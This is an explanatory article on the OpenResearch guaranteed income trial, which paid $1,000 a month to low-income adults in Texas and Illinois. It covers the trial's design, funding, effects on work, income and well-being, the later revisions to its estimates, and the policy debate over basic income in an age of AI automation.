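# What the OpenResearch cash study means for universal basic income in an age of AI automation

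## What did the OpenResearch study test, and what did it find?

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional and lasting cash payment to everyone, whatever their income or work. A guaranteed income is also regular and unconditional, but it goes only to a chosen group, usually people on low incomes. The OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study tested a guaranteed income. From November 2020 to October 2023, two nonprofits paid 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, and paid another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. The money went only to selected people, who knew it would stop after three years, so "basic income study", as the press tended to call it, is a loose description.

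Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, offered to fund such an experiment in 2016, according to OPB's *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid* (2024). *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study* (Baggott, 2024) traces the project to his view that people may need some kind of basic income once AI takes over their work. The lab that organized the research began in 2015 as YC Research and was renamed OpenResearch in 2020. Altman sits on its board, according to OpenResearch's *Research organization with a startup mentality*. Elizabeth Rhodes, OpenResearch's research director, led the study with academics from several universities.

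The main findings on work come from *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), a working paper whose first author, Eva Vivalt, is an economist at the University of Toronto. The team has since made important revisions, so figures here come from the January 2026 version unless another date is given.

### How the trial worked

Participants had to be between 21 and 40, with a 2019 household income of no more than three times the US federal poverty level. Most had incomes well below that limit. Household income averaged about $29,900, so $1,000 a month raised it by roughly 40%. At the start, 58% had a job, 57% had children at home and about 20% had a bachelor's degree.

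The extra cash could have made some people lose their benefits, so the nonprofits excluded households receiving Supplemental Security Income (federal cash aid for poor people who are elderly or disabled), individuals on federal disability insurance, and anyone in publicly subsidized housing. Illinois passed a law to protect most other aid, including food assistance and Medicaid, while in Texas the protection covered only Medicaid and energy assistance. The trial therefore offers no direct evidence on people who already depend on disability benefits, an important gap for anyone who wants to replace existing welfare with cash.

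A randomized trial assigns people by chance to a treatment group or a control group, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment. Recruitment letters invited people into a program paying "$50 or more" a month. All 3,000 people who enrolled received $50 a month at first. After enrollment closed, a lottery gave each of them a one-in-three chance of receiving $1,000 a month instead. Holding the lottery later let the researchers see who dropped out early before they formed the groups.

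The control group received its $50 mainly to keep its members answering surveys. This seems to have worked, as 97% of participants responded at about 18 months and 96% at about 30 months, which are very good rates for a three-year study. The US government's experiments between 1968 and 1980 with a negative income tax, a cash benefit that shrinks as earnings rise, suffered from uneven dropout and misreported income, as Vivalt and colleagues pointed out in the first version of their paper.

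Unlike most American cash aid, the payments also did not shrink when a recipient earned more. Aid that shrinks discourages work in two ways, because people have more money and they keep less of each extra dollar they earn. The study's payments discouraged work only in the first way, which economists call an income effect.

The researchers combined participants' own reports with outside records. Interviewers from the University of Michigan conducted the two long surveys, and participants also filled in short monthly questionnaires online and kept 24-hour time diaries in a phone app. With participants' consent, the team added college enrollment records, credit reports, and the quarterly earnings that employers report to state unemployment insurance agencies. The state records cover about 1,900 of the 3,000 participants, because some people declined and the agencies could not match everyone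 who agreed. Because the pandemic overlapped with the first year, the researchers had decided in advance to give later data more weight, with 70% on the final long survey and 30% on the earlier one. The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) maintains an evidence clearinghouse that gives the study's findings its top quality rating.

### What it cost and who paid

Monthly payments of $1,000 to 1,000 people and $50 to 2,000 people come to $1.1 million a month, or $13.2 million a year and $39.6 million over three years for the payments alone. The annual total matches the grants listed in a charity's tax returns on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit filings. The 2021 return from the charity, UBI Charitable, lists grants of exactly $13.2 million, split almost evenly between CitySquare in Dallas and Heartland Alliance in Chicago. The 2022 return lists the same grants to the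 dollar.

It is less clear who provided the $39.6 million. Baggott attributes $24 million of it to OpenAI, by way of OpenResearch. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food* lists $14 million from Altman personally, $15 million from the Twitter founder Jack Dorsey and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab, out of $45 million distributed. Payments under the study's design would add up to less than $45 million, even with the $50 a month that everyone received before the lottery (under $2 million in all), so that total may include running costs. The two lists of donors may be compatible. If OpenAI gave the $9.5 million not covered by The Decoder's three donors, then OpenAI and Altman together gave about $24 million, but this is a guess. OpenAI confirms in its 2024 tax return that it sponsored "a comprehensive basic income study".

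The research cost money on top of the payments. Baggott credits grants from the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, and Cotter (2023), in *Research update*, adds individual philanthropists, foundations and businesses as OpenResearch funders. The lab spent about $11.3 million on all its activities from 2021 to 2023, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Open Research Lab Inc*. Adding that to the payments would put the study's total cost very roughly at $50 million. The estimate is imprecise because the lab had other projects and its spending began before the payments did.

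### What happened to work and income

People who received $1,000 a month worked somewhat less than the control group, who received $50 a month. Their personal income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. On the study's preferred measure, about 59% of them had a job, compared with 63% of the control group, a difference of 4.1 percentage points. They also worked one to two fewer hours a week, or around 5% less.

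Most of the reduction came from people being out of work altogether. The drop in employment came mainly from recipients leaving their primary job rather than a second one. Spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months.

Partners cut their hours too. In the surveys, participants worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and participants and their partners together worked about 2.5 fewer, so partners accounted for about half of the combined drop. This result is less certain than the others because the researchers had not planned the test in advance, and the result is not statistically significant after they correct for running many tests.

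In the app diaries, work fell by about 1.4 hours a week, or 12 minutes a day. The largest share of that time went to leisure, followed by travel other than commuting and a mixed category of other activities. The increase in leisure is only weakly statistically significant, though, because there were so few minutes to divide up. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job search or self-improvement.

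In the employer records that ACF tabulates, the employment gap between the groups grew from 3.7 points in the sixth quarter to 7.0 points in the eleventh, then narrowed. In some quarters near the end of the three years, it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Recipients were also taking more steps to find work in the final year, and the authors suggest that the approaching end of the payments may explain both changes. A smaller gap remained in the state records after the payments stopped, but it was not statistically significant.

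Both groups earned more as the study went on, while wages for low-paid workers were rising fast. The $1,800 is how much less recipients earned than the control group, not a drop in their earnings over time. Control households averaged about $48,000 a year in the later surveys.

The authors also built this figure from several estimates. Wages, measured by pooling state records with survey answers, fell by about $1,590, and small declines in self-employment, gig and other income add about $200 to the fall. The wage estimate has a standard error of roughly $900, so on its own it falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 95% level. A cruder survey measure, based mostly on one question about the year's employment income, gave a larger and much more certain fall of $2,400. The same kind of question for households gave a fall of $4,300, which the authors judged too high. They scaled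 it down by the ratio of their two personal figures ($1,800 to $2,400), which gives about $3,200. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, so the household figure should be treated as a rough estimate.

The two groups' payments differed by $950 a month, or $11,400 a year. Excluding the payments, personal income fell by 16 cents per dollar of that difference, or about $1,800 a year, and household income fell by 28 cents per dollar, or about $3,200. The average recipient household therefore finished about $8,200 a year ahead of a control household. Lower earnings reduced tax revenue only slightly, by about 4 cents per dollar transferred, mostly in payroll tax.

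Participants in their twenties and those without a degree appear to have cut back more than average, while older participants changed very little. The researchers treat these subgroup results as exploratory.

### How the estimates changed

The version that made headlines in July 2024 had smaller effects.

| Estimate | July 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in personal income, excluding the payments | $1,500 a year | $1,800 a year | $1,800 a year |
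| Fall in labor market participation | 2.0 points | 3.9 points | 4.1 points |
| Fall in weekly hours | 1.3 to 1.4 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Personal income lost per dollar received | at least 12 cents | 16 cents | 16 cents |
| Household income lost per dollar received | at least 21 cents | 29 cents | 28 cents |
| Hourly wage gains ruled out | above 73 cents | above 60 cents | above 58 cents |

The estimated fall in employment doubled, seemingly mainly because Vivalt and colleagues added state unemployment insurance records to the survey data in the September 2025 revision. The state records tended to show larger effects. In the January 2026 version, the estimated fall is 2.3 percentage points using the surveys alone, close to the original 2.0, compared with 6.6 using the state records alone and 4.1 using both.

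State records miss much contract, temporary and gig work, so they would exaggerate the drop if recipients had moved into those jobs. The authors looked for such a shift and found no evidence of it. Surveys can also be wrong, because they depend on what people remember and choose to report. The pooled figure is a sensible compromise, but its margin of error runs from just under 1 point to more than 7, a range that easily includes the first estimate. The main text of the January paper gives no specific reason for the last change, from 3.9 to 4.1.

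In 2024, people debated the figures in the first column. Those figures still circulate, partly because OpenResearch's *NBER Working Paper* page carries the original abstract.

### Where the money went, and what else changed

Recipients spent more on nearly everything. Their measured spending rose by $284 a month, compared with a control group average of about $4,170. Everyday goods and services accounted for $133 of the increase. The rest was split fairly evenly among housing, durable goods, human capital (education, health care and children), and gifts and other expenses. Vivalt told Baggott that perhaps 1% of the transfers went on things like gambling, smoking or alcohol.

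But $284 is only about 30% of the extra $950. Reduced household income accounts for another 28 cents of each dollar, and savings account for none, which leaves 44 cents unexplained. Vivalt and colleagues think most of the missing money is spending that the surveys missed, since household surveys are known to undercount it. When they scaled up each category to correct for the usual undercount, the unexplained part fell to 25 cents. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the spending results are less exact than they look.

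The companion paper on household finances, led by the economist Alexander Bartik, found that the cash hardly changed recipients' net worth. They gained at most about $2,000 in assets over the study and took on $1,000 to $2,000 more debt. They felt better about their finances for a while, but delinquencies did not change substantially.

The OpenResearch study tested whether cash transfers let people hold out for a better job, as supporters often hope, and found no improvement across 35 measures of job quality, from benefits and training to how fairly a boss treats people. Hourly wages among those with jobs were 13 cents lower on average, and the data rule out gains above 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more likely to have applied for work but sent out fewer applications. Some did use the money to move to better jobs, but too few to shift the average. United for Impact's *8-year study on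 guaranteed income programs publishes findings* describes a woman who used the cash to take a pay cut for an entry-level post with prospects, and two years later moved into a salaried job earning close to six figures.

Recipients also reported more interest in starting a business and more willingness to take financial risks, but the increase in businesses started was close to zero and not statistically significant. An increase of up to 2.5 percentage points remains possible, and the estimate was rising by the third year. The businesses were small. One person printed T-shirts, and another bought a vending machine for an apartment block. The payments had no significant effect on education overall. Recipients in their twenties seem to have completed somewhat more education, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on.

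A companion paper found that parents spent more on their children, but the children's educational outcomes did not improve substantially. OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study Executive Summary* (2024) acknowledges that cash alone cannot fix chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

The companion paper on health, led by the economist Sarah Miller, found no improvement in physical health and ruled out even small gains, including in biomarkers from blood samples. Recipients were 4.2 percentage points more likely to report a disability, on a base of 31%, though the difference was no longer statistically significant by the final survey. Miller and her coauthors suggest that more medical care may have led to more diagnoses, or that people out of work may come to see themselves as disabled.

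Stress, mental health and food security all improved in the first year, as did every component of the study's measure of well-being, including life satisfaction. The gains then faded, and by the second year the effects on well-being were smaller and no longer statistically significant. By the end of the study, the estimates were slightly below zero but statistically indistinguishable from it.

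## Do the results weaken or strengthen the case for a basic income?

When the first results came out in July 2024, reporters drew opposite conclusions. OPB carried a report that recipients spent the money on food, rent and transportation and worked "a bit less". Scientific American's *Basic Income Gives Money without Strings. Here's How People Spend It* also stressed spending on basic needs and help for family and friends. Reason, a libertarian magazine, focused on the lost earnings and the lack of investment in education, and *Results from the Largest 'Universal Basic Income' Study in the U.S* appeared under a headline ending "They're Not Good". Coverage of cash experiments is often split in this way. Jain Family Institute's *Guaranteed Income In The Wild* quotes three headlines about one study, which it does not name. In one, the cash left poor people worse off; in another, it had proved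 its worth; and in the third, the verdict was still incomplete.

Vivalt and colleagues wrote that their results "provide support for both sides", and the line is still in the 2026 version. They meant a fairly narrow debate between people who fear that cash makes recipients work less and depend on future payments, and people who hope that it leads to better jobs, new businesses or more education. The trial found a clear fall in work but little more than hints of those benefits, so "both sides" overstates the support for the optimists. Much of the public argument, though, has been about what a basic income is for, and the trial could not settle that.

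### Is the fall in work a cost?

Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, told OPB that a system in which people contribute to society through work is more promising than one where poor people "just get a check". He worried that a permanent program would deepen a long decline in employment among some groups. He would rather expand tax credits for low-income workers. For example, someone who lost a $40,000 job and could find only a $25,000 one might get the missing $15,000 from the government if they took the new job.

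This alternative has some experimental support. Paycheck Plus, a tax credit for low-income workers without dependent children, raised employment in New York by 2 to 3 percentage points in its second and third years, according to the literature review by Vivalt and colleagues. In Atlanta, the gain was about one percentage point and not statistically significant. Earnings did not rise significantly in either city.

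Most of the fall in work came from the roughly four in every hundred recipients, on the current estimate, who would otherwise have had a job and did not. Advocates of basic income call the fall trivial, and UBI Works' *Basic income ended poverty, with minimal impact on work beyond single parents* compares it to an extra 15-minute break each day. The arithmetic is right, since 1.3 hours a week is about 15 minutes per working day, but the comparison is misleading because it spreads the fall evenly across all recipients.

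UBI Works also puts recipients $10,500 a year ahead of the control group. That seems to be $12,000 minus the original $1,500 fall in personal income, which ignores the $600 a year the control group received and partners' lower earnings. The revised household figure is nearer $8,200. This is still a lot of money for these families, but it did not end poverty. The full $12,000 is only about half the federal poverty line for a family of three, so a family with little other income would have stayed poor.

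Jesús Gerena, who runs UpTogether, a nonprofit that manages cash programs, accepts the figures but rejects the idea that they are bad news. Gerena (2024), in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, blamed the negative coverage on stereotypes of poor people as lazy. He thinks people deserve to get by on one job, spend time with their children, care for relatives and have fun. The time diaries best support his point about fun, since leisure gained the most time and childcare hardly any. In a related point, Vivalt and colleagues conclude that recipients showed by their own choices that they highly value time away from work.

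Economists can put the recipients' gain and the public cost on one scale, the marginal value of public funds (MVPF):

MVPF = benefit to recipients ÷ net cost to the government

A dollar of cash is worth a dollar to the person who gets it, so the top of the fraction is 1. Lost earnings do not reduce it. Under the standard reasoning, which Kasy and Lehner (2026) explain in *Welfare for the 21st century*, a small change in behavior hardly affects people's welfare if they were already making the best choice they could, though it may affect tax revenue. Someone who works one hour less at $15 an hour loses $15 but gains an hour of free time worth about $15 to them. This is also why economists do not usually regard a fall in work from an income effect as a distortion, as Vivalt and colleagues noted in 2024.

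The bottom of the fraction is the dollar paid out plus any tax the government loses. If household earnings fall by 28 cents per dollar transferred and the government taxes earnings at an illustrative 20%, it loses 5.6 cents, and the ratio is 1 ÷ 1.056, or about 0.95. Vivalt and colleagues estimate a loss of about 4 cents, which gives a ratio of about 0.96. On this measure, the fall in work makes the transfer only slightly more expensive.

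A ratio near one means that little value is lost between the government and the recipient, but cash may still not be the best use of the money. In *The Reports of UBI's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, the basic income advocate Santens lists lower ratios for housing vouchers (0.7), food assistance (0.61) and job training (0.44). But he also gives ratios between 2 and 5 for the best programs in children's education and health care, which is an argument for spending the next dollar there. Long-term benefits to recipients' children could raise the ratio for cash too, but nobody has measured them yet.

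The biggest omission is the taxes that would pay for a universal scheme. Paying $12,000 a year to roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion before the government taxed any of it back. Higher tax rates discourage work, but the OpenResearch study could not test this because nobody's taxes rose to fund the payments. If each extra dollar of revenue cost taxpayers $1.30 (an invented figure) once their reduced work and other responses were counted, the scheme would take $1.30 from them to deliver about 96 cents of benefit. That can still be worth doing if a dollar matters much more to a poor person than to a rich one, but supporters have to make that argument.

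In the trial, participants who started above the poverty line seem to have cut their earnings by more than poorer ones. If that pattern holds further up the income scale, a payment that also reached the middle class could reduce work by more than the trial did, unless taxes took the money back.

### Do fading gains count against cash?

The journalist Kelsey Piper renewed the debate in August 2025 with *Giving people money helped less than I thought it would*, published in The Argument. She compared the OpenResearch results with those of two other randomized trials. Baby's First Years gave low-income new mothers $333 a month, against $20 for the control group, and found no effect on the mothers' stress or health or on their children's development. A trial in Compton, California, paid about $500 a month for two years and found no significant effect on psychological well-being or financial security,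 while recipients' other income fell by $333 a month. OpenResearch paid far more, but its early improvements in stress and well-being still faded. Piper concluded that cash is best used in emergencies and for narrower groups, such as pregnant women and victims of domestic violence. She argued that ending chronic poverty will take better education, health care and housing.

Neither she nor the researchers think money is useless. Sarah Miller, who led the health paper, told her that if more income made people worse off, recessions would be good. Miller also said benefits are hard to detect because one person buys a car, another takes a vacation, and a third spends the money on children, so the average effect on any one outcome is small. This explanation is plausible for outcomes like education or debt but works less well for life satisfaction, since a question about how people feel should pick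 up the benefit whatever they bought.

The welfare-policy writer Matt Bruenig rejected Piper's standard. In Bruenig and Piper's *Mad Libs*, he argued that cash benefits exist to provide an income to people who cannot get one from the labor market, and to make living standards more equal. He imagined a researcher reporting that a retiree still had no job after four years of payments. He pointed out that poverty among elderly Americans fell from 35% to 10% as Social Security pensions grew, and that child poverty halved when Congress expanded the child tax credit in 2021, then doubled when the expansion lapsed.

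If the purpose of cash is to make poor people less poor, the OpenResearch payments succeeded, because recipient households had much more money even after their earnings fell. But almost any transfer would pass that test. Bruenig's best examples are people whom nobody expects to work, while the trial enrolled working-age adults, so its effect on work matters more than it would for a pension. Bruenig has an answer to this, since he counts "refuge from the labor market" among the proper aims of a welfare state.

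Piper replied that cash can belong in every welfare state and still be the wrong way to spend the next dollar. Federal transfers to individuals have grown about eightfold since 1969 after inflation, to $3.2 trillion, though that total covers much more than aid to the poor. On the poverty measure she prefers, the share of Americans who are poor after transfers fell from 22.5% to 11%, while the share who are poor before transfers fell only from 24% to 22%. Bruenig can point out that transfers now cut the poverty rate in half, and Piper that almost as large a share of Americans needs them as in 1969.

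Their positions on policy are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that funded some early American pilots, now accepts part of Piper's case. Its *Guaranteed Income* describes the effects of cash as largest and most consistent "at moments of transition", such as after release from prison. That favors well-timed payments over permanent payments to everyone. Santens objects that governments are bad at spotting need in time, whereas a universal payment would already be arriving when a crisis hits. This is a good argument for universality, but it depends on how well welfare offices work, which the OpenResearch study did not test.

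In *What cash can and can't do*, Yglesias (2025) called the findings disappointing and was irritated by people on the left and right who claimed to have expected them. Cash had produced lasting gains in assets and health in poor countries, so it was reasonable to hope for similar gains in the United States. One possible explanation for the difference is that poor Kenyans are average people in a very poor country, while poor Americans often have other problems that money does not fix. Yglesias noted that people could have explained the opposite results just as neatly.

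Before the results were known, Vivalt and colleagues collected forecasts from economists and from users of an online prediction platform. On average, the forecasters expected recipients' hourly wages to rise by about 90 cents and their enrollment in college or other post-secondary programs to rise by 4 percentage points. Neither happened, so the results surprised the forecasters as well as journalists.

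### Did the pandemic distort the results?

Santens thinks that poor results from any cash experiment run between 2020 and 2023 would not show that cash doesn't work, because conditions were so unusual. Pandemic stress may have outweighed any relief the cash brought. Government aid may also have dwarfed the payments. A couple who both lost their jobs in 2020 might have drawn $6,400 a month in unemployment pay, and with two children they would also have received $11,400 in stimulus checks. By mid-2022, inflation was adding about $1,000 a month to the costs of a family of four. Santens also points to Stockton, California, where payments of $500 a month began in February 2019. Recipients' mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement vanished after the pandemic arrived.

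The control group lived through the same pandemic and paid the same prices, so these events could not create a gap between the groups on their own. They could still change how much difference $1,000 makes, as Santens argues, but the timing fits his account badly. In the OpenResearch study, the gains in well-being came when the disruption was greatest and faded after vaccines became widely available. Stockton had the opposite pattern. Inflation is a better explanation for the fading, because it rose sharply at about the same time. Vivalt and colleagues instead cite research on how people get used to better circumstances, but their data cannot clearly separate the two explanations.

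The objection is weaker still for employment, because most of the fall in work came late. Vivalt (2025) reported in January that the effects grew over time in both the surveys and the state records. On September 2, eleven days before Santens published his essay, she posted an updated chart of how employment changed over the study. The main estimates also give extra weight to later data, which limits the pandemic's influence on them.

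Those years were also unusual because wages for low-paid workers were rising fast, and people may leave a job more readily when they expect to find another. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) found no clear relationship between when 30 randomized pilots took place and their effects on employment. But all 30 overlapped with the pandemic or its aftermath, so there was no normal period to compare them with.

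### Is the study typical?

Corinth and Mayhew of the American Enterprise Institute counted 122 guaranteed income pilots in the United States between 2017 and 2025, with more than 40,000 recipients and about $481 million in payments. Only 52 have published results on individuals, and 30 are randomized trials that report employment. The share of people with a job rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across those 30 trials, but fell by 3.2 points in the four largest.

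| Trial | Recipients | Payments | Change in share employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG:LEAP, Los Angeles | 3,202 | $1,000 a month for 12 months | −4 points |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | 1,067 | up to $400 a month for 9 months | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch, Texas and Illinois | 1,000 | $1,000 a month for 36 months | −4.1 points |
| Compton Pledge, California | 695 | about $500 a month for 24 months | −5 points |

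The averages differ partly because the first counts every pilot equally. A scheme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 130 recipients and a gain of 17 points, counts as much as the Los Angeles trial. Weighting the 30 results by number of recipients turns the average gain of 0.8 points into a loss of about 0.4. Corinth and Mayhew warn that the pilots differ too much to pool with confidence, so the weighted average is only a check on how fragile the positive one is.

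Small trials are also very noisy. Five of the 30 had 110 recipients and 132 people in the control group. At that size, chance alone can easily shift the employment gap by 12 points in either direction, so the trials could not reliably detect a true fall of 4 points. Their estimates ranged from −10 to +2 points.

Noise raises results as often as it lowers them, but dropout can bias them in one direction. On average, the pilots lost track of 37% of their participants. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in each group have jobs, and the cash has no effect on employment. All the recipients keep answering surveys, but 30 workers and 10 people without jobs in the control group stop. Only 20 of the remaining 60 have jobs, or 33%, so the cash appears to have raised employment by 17 points. If mostly jobless people had left the control group instead, the cash would appear to have lowered employment. Large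 trials can also have high dropout, and BIG:LEAP lost 55% of its original sample. OpenResearch is unusual because it was large, ran for a long time and kept nearly all its participants.

Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from over 40 pilots: cash "strengthens—not undermines—employment". The report combines randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts, and some of its most striking figures lack a control group for comparison. For example, employment rose from 37% to 66% during a pilot in Seattle, but many people who received no extra cash also found work as the economy recovered from the pandemic. UBI Works reports that the incomes of OpenResearch recipients, not counting the payments, rose 67% over the study. The control group's incomes rose more, by 72%.

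The findings also depend on how employment is measured. The Economic Security Project reports that full-time employment among recipients in Ithaca, New York, rose by 10 percentage points, while Corinth and Mayhew, who count any paid work, find no effect there. Both can be right if people moved from part-time to full-time jobs. The Economic Security Project's treatment of the OpenResearch study is harder to defend. Its memo mentions that single parents in Texas and Illinois became less likely to hold two jobs but omits the overall fall in employment, which came mainly from people leaving their main job.

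Some advocates and critics overstate what the pilots show. An October 2025 press release, *Results Are In for More Than Two Dozen Guaranteed Income Studies*, said that "not a single pilot has shown decreased employment", but 15 of the 30 trials in Corinth and Mayhew's table have negative estimates, though many of those are small enough to be due to chance. The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show* treats the pilots as conclusive evidence on UBI, even though fewer than a quarter of them offer randomized evidence on employment and none tested a permanent payment to everyone.

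The OpenResearch estimate looks fairly typical compared with older research on how extra income affects work. Corinth and Mayhew calculate that a 10% rise in income lowered employment in the trial by about 1.8%. Two major reviews of earlier studies put the drop between zero and 1.2%, so the trial's effect is in the expected direction but somewhat larger. This trial is a better guide than the average of 30 pilots, or a count of the favorable ones, to how much less people work when they receive $1,000 a month.

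## How does Eva Vivalt say the findings should be read?

Eva Vivalt, the first author of the employment paper, also studies how people interpret research and how well they predict its results. In her *Extended Bio*, she lists three randomized trials of guaranteed income and the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website she co-founded where researchers collect forecasts of a study's results in advance. In work with Aidan Coville of the World Bank, she found that government officials changed their minds more when a result beat their expectations than when it fell short by the same amount. She has also reported that people react too strongly to imprecise findings and too weakly to precise ones.

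Vivalt discussed the OpenResearch study in Clearer Thinking's *What effects does guaranteed income have on U.S. citizens?* (2024), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. In her view, the results are no reason to reject cash payments, but a government that wants them should "do it for the right reasons". Those reasons are that cash improves people's finances for a while and gives them more choice over how they spend their time. Better jobs are not one of them, because the study found no improvement in job quality.

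Vivalt does not count the extra leisure as a failure. "There's no judgment of people spending more time on leisure," she told a University of Toronto newsletter in 2024. But she told Greenberg that a policymaker might reasonably care how people use their time, because studying or looking after relatives can benefit society more than leisure. Her reading therefore does not settle whether taxpayers should pay for other people's free time.

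### Why the study did not test a UBI

Vivalt gave Greenberg two reasons why the study was not a test of UBI. The first was that the payment was not universal. A thousand recipients spread over 19 counties are too few to change prices or wages, so the trial could not detect general equilibrium effects, the changes in prices, wages and taxes that appear only when everyone in an economy gets the payment.

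Her example was inflation. If everyone had more to spend and businesses could not produce more, prices would rise and $1,000 would buy less. Both the benefits and the fall in work would then probably be smaller than in the trial. Paying for the scheme through taxes would limit the inflation, because taxpayers would have less to spend, but higher tax rates could discourage work. Employers who lost staff might also raise wages, which would draw some people back to work. Some of these effects would offset others, and the trial cannot show what the overall result would be.

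The second reason is that the payments stopped after three years. Vivalt pointed out that people who know the end date can use the time to set themselves up for a good job afterward. They also have a reason to keep a job they will need when the payments end. A permanent payment would remove both motives, so it would probably reduce work more than the trial did. It might also make a long degree or a new business feel safer, which could raise earnings later.

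Standard economic theory predicts that people will respond very differently to temporary and permanent payments, because they spread a windfall over the rest of their lives. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that a typical 30-year-old in the study should have used only about 10% of the money during the three years, or about $95 of the extra $950 a month, on purchases or time off, and saved the rest. Someone with a lifelong payment has no need to save it for later, so under this model they would use far more of it each month and cut their work by far more.

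Recipients instead seem to have used nearly all the money as it arrived, much as they might have used a permanent payment. This suggests that making the payment permanent would increase the fall in work by less than the model predicts, though people who never expected to need another job could still behave differently.

Greenberg suggested that the trial might resemble the early years of a real UBI, when people could not be sure the next government would keep it. Vivalt agreed this was possible.

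She also thinks testing a guaranteed income made the study more useful, because governments are more likely to adopt one than a UBI. Recent American policy mostly supports her view. Inclusive Economy Lab's *Policymakers' Report* (2025) counts over 150 unconditional cash programs launched in recent years, and MSN's *Cook County, which includes Chicago, has made its guaranteed minimum income permanent* describes one that will continue under the county's 2026 budget. But South Dakota, Idaho, Iowa and Arkansas have banned local guaranteed income programs, according to United for Impact.

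### What an average can hide

Like her coauthor Sarah Miller, Vivalt attributes the weak effects on many outcomes mainly to differences in how people used the money. If cash let 100 people each achieve one thing they wanted, and their goals were divided evenly among ten outcomes, everyone would benefit, but each outcome would improve for only 10 of the 100. If only a third of the people achieved their goals, the effect on each outcome would be about 3 percentage points, which can be hard to detect even in a large trial.

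She calls cash "an imprecise tool" for this reason. A government that wants to improve health may get more for its money from a health program, but recipients then have less freedom to decide what they need.

The argument is reasonable, but people could use it to excuse almost any disappointing result after the fact. To test it, researchers have to know what people wanted before the money arrived. Vivalt is doing this in two newer trials with several of her OpenResearch coauthors. *Unconditional cash transfers in Chicago and Cook County*, by Abdul-Razzak, Bartik and colleagues, describes the designs. Chicago paid 5,000 people $500 a month for one year, with a control group of about 7,000. Cook County paid 3,250 people the same amount for two years, with a control group of about 9,000.

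Both programs asked applicants to rank their needs and priorities before the lottery, so the researchers can check whether the cash had larger effects on what each person said mattered most. If it did, the ordinary averages have understated the benefits. If people made little progress even on their own priorities, differences in people's goals cannot explain the weak results.

The applicants' answers were less varied than Vivalt's explanation suggests. *Cook County Promise Pilot* (Leader-Smith, Schexnider and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost three-quarters of respondents chose paying bills, followed by paying off debts, reducing stress, saving money and finding a new place to live. *A First Look* (Brady, Croes and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar top five in Chicago, with a new job or promotion in place of reducing stress.

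When most people share a goal, progress toward it should show up in the average. Yet in the OpenResearch study, delinquencies barely changed and debt rose slightly. Varied goals are therefore a better explanation for the weak effects on education than for the weak effects on household finances. The comparison is rough, because applicants in Chicago and Cook County were on average more than ten years older than the OpenResearch participants and had lower household incomes.

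### What economists expected

To collect advance forecasts, the OpenResearch team emailed 795 researchers affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of mostly senior economists. Of these, 136 completed the survey, and 43 answered the questions on employment. Users of the Social Science Prediction Platform also gave forecasts, including members of a paid panel who answer nearly every survey on the site.

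| Outcome | What NBER economists expected | What happened near the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | a somewhat smaller fall than the study found | a moderate fall |
| Hourly wages | a rise | 20 cents lower, not statistically significant |
| Searching for work | less common | 7 percentage points more common |
| Enrollment in college or similar programs | 2.4 to 3.1 points higher | 0.4 points higher, not statistically significant |

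Vivalt told Greenberg that the economists "weren't too far off" on labor supply but "pretty wildly off" on other outcomes. Her comment on labor supply needs updating, because she made it before the team added state employment records to the main estimate. The average forecast is still consistent with the survey results, which the economists were asked to predict, but it falls outside the margin of error of the larger combined estimate that the team now prefers. Individual forecasts also varied widely, so relying on any one economist would have been risky.

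Vivalt and colleagues suggest that economists may have got the job search forecast wrong because they overlooked that people who had stopped working would need jobs again as the payments ended. Vivalt was most surprised by how much partners cut their hours.

In November 2025, Vivalt and the economist Stefano DellaVigna, who set up the platform with her, analyzed more than 50,000 forecasts from its first 100 studies. Forecasters tended to overestimate the effects of treatments, though their predictions were still informative. The more confident they were, the less accurate they tended to be. The OpenResearch forecasts fit this pattern of overestimation for wages and education but not for employment, where economists underestimated the effect. The economists were too optimistic about cash in general, rather than prone to expect large effects of every kind.

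### Why the gains in well-being faded

Vivalt thinks the first-year gains in well-being and mental health faded mainly because of hedonic adaptation, people's tendency to get used to better or worse circumstances. She also suggested that recipients may have felt stressed as the end of the payments approached.

That second explanation can account for only part of the pattern. The gains had shrunk by the second year, when recipients still had a year or more of payments ahead of them. Adaptation fits the timing better, but people don't always adapt. Vivalt and colleagues cite research that found lasting improvements in lottery winners' well-being. Lottery prizes can be much larger and have no end date, so a permanent income might also have longer-lasting effects than three years of payments.

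Because the early benefits faded, Vivalt said, the team "would have concluded something very different" had it looked only at the first year. A one-year study would also have understated how much the cash reduced work. Many American pilots lasted a year or less, so any mental health improvements they reported deserve caution. Long trials are expensive, however. Vivalt put the total cost of the OpenResearch project at over $60 million, which is a better figure than the roughly $50 million that public filings suggest, because the filings probably omit some research grants.

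### Why cash seems to do more in poorer countries

Vivalt called the American results "somewhat disappointing" next to those from poorer countries. In a review of 115 studies covering 72 programs in low- and middle-income countries, cash had clear positive effects on ten of thirteen outcomes, including income, assets and psychological well-being (summary reproduced in Knight, 2026, *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash*). Cash increased labor supply in those programs, the opposite of the OpenResearch result.

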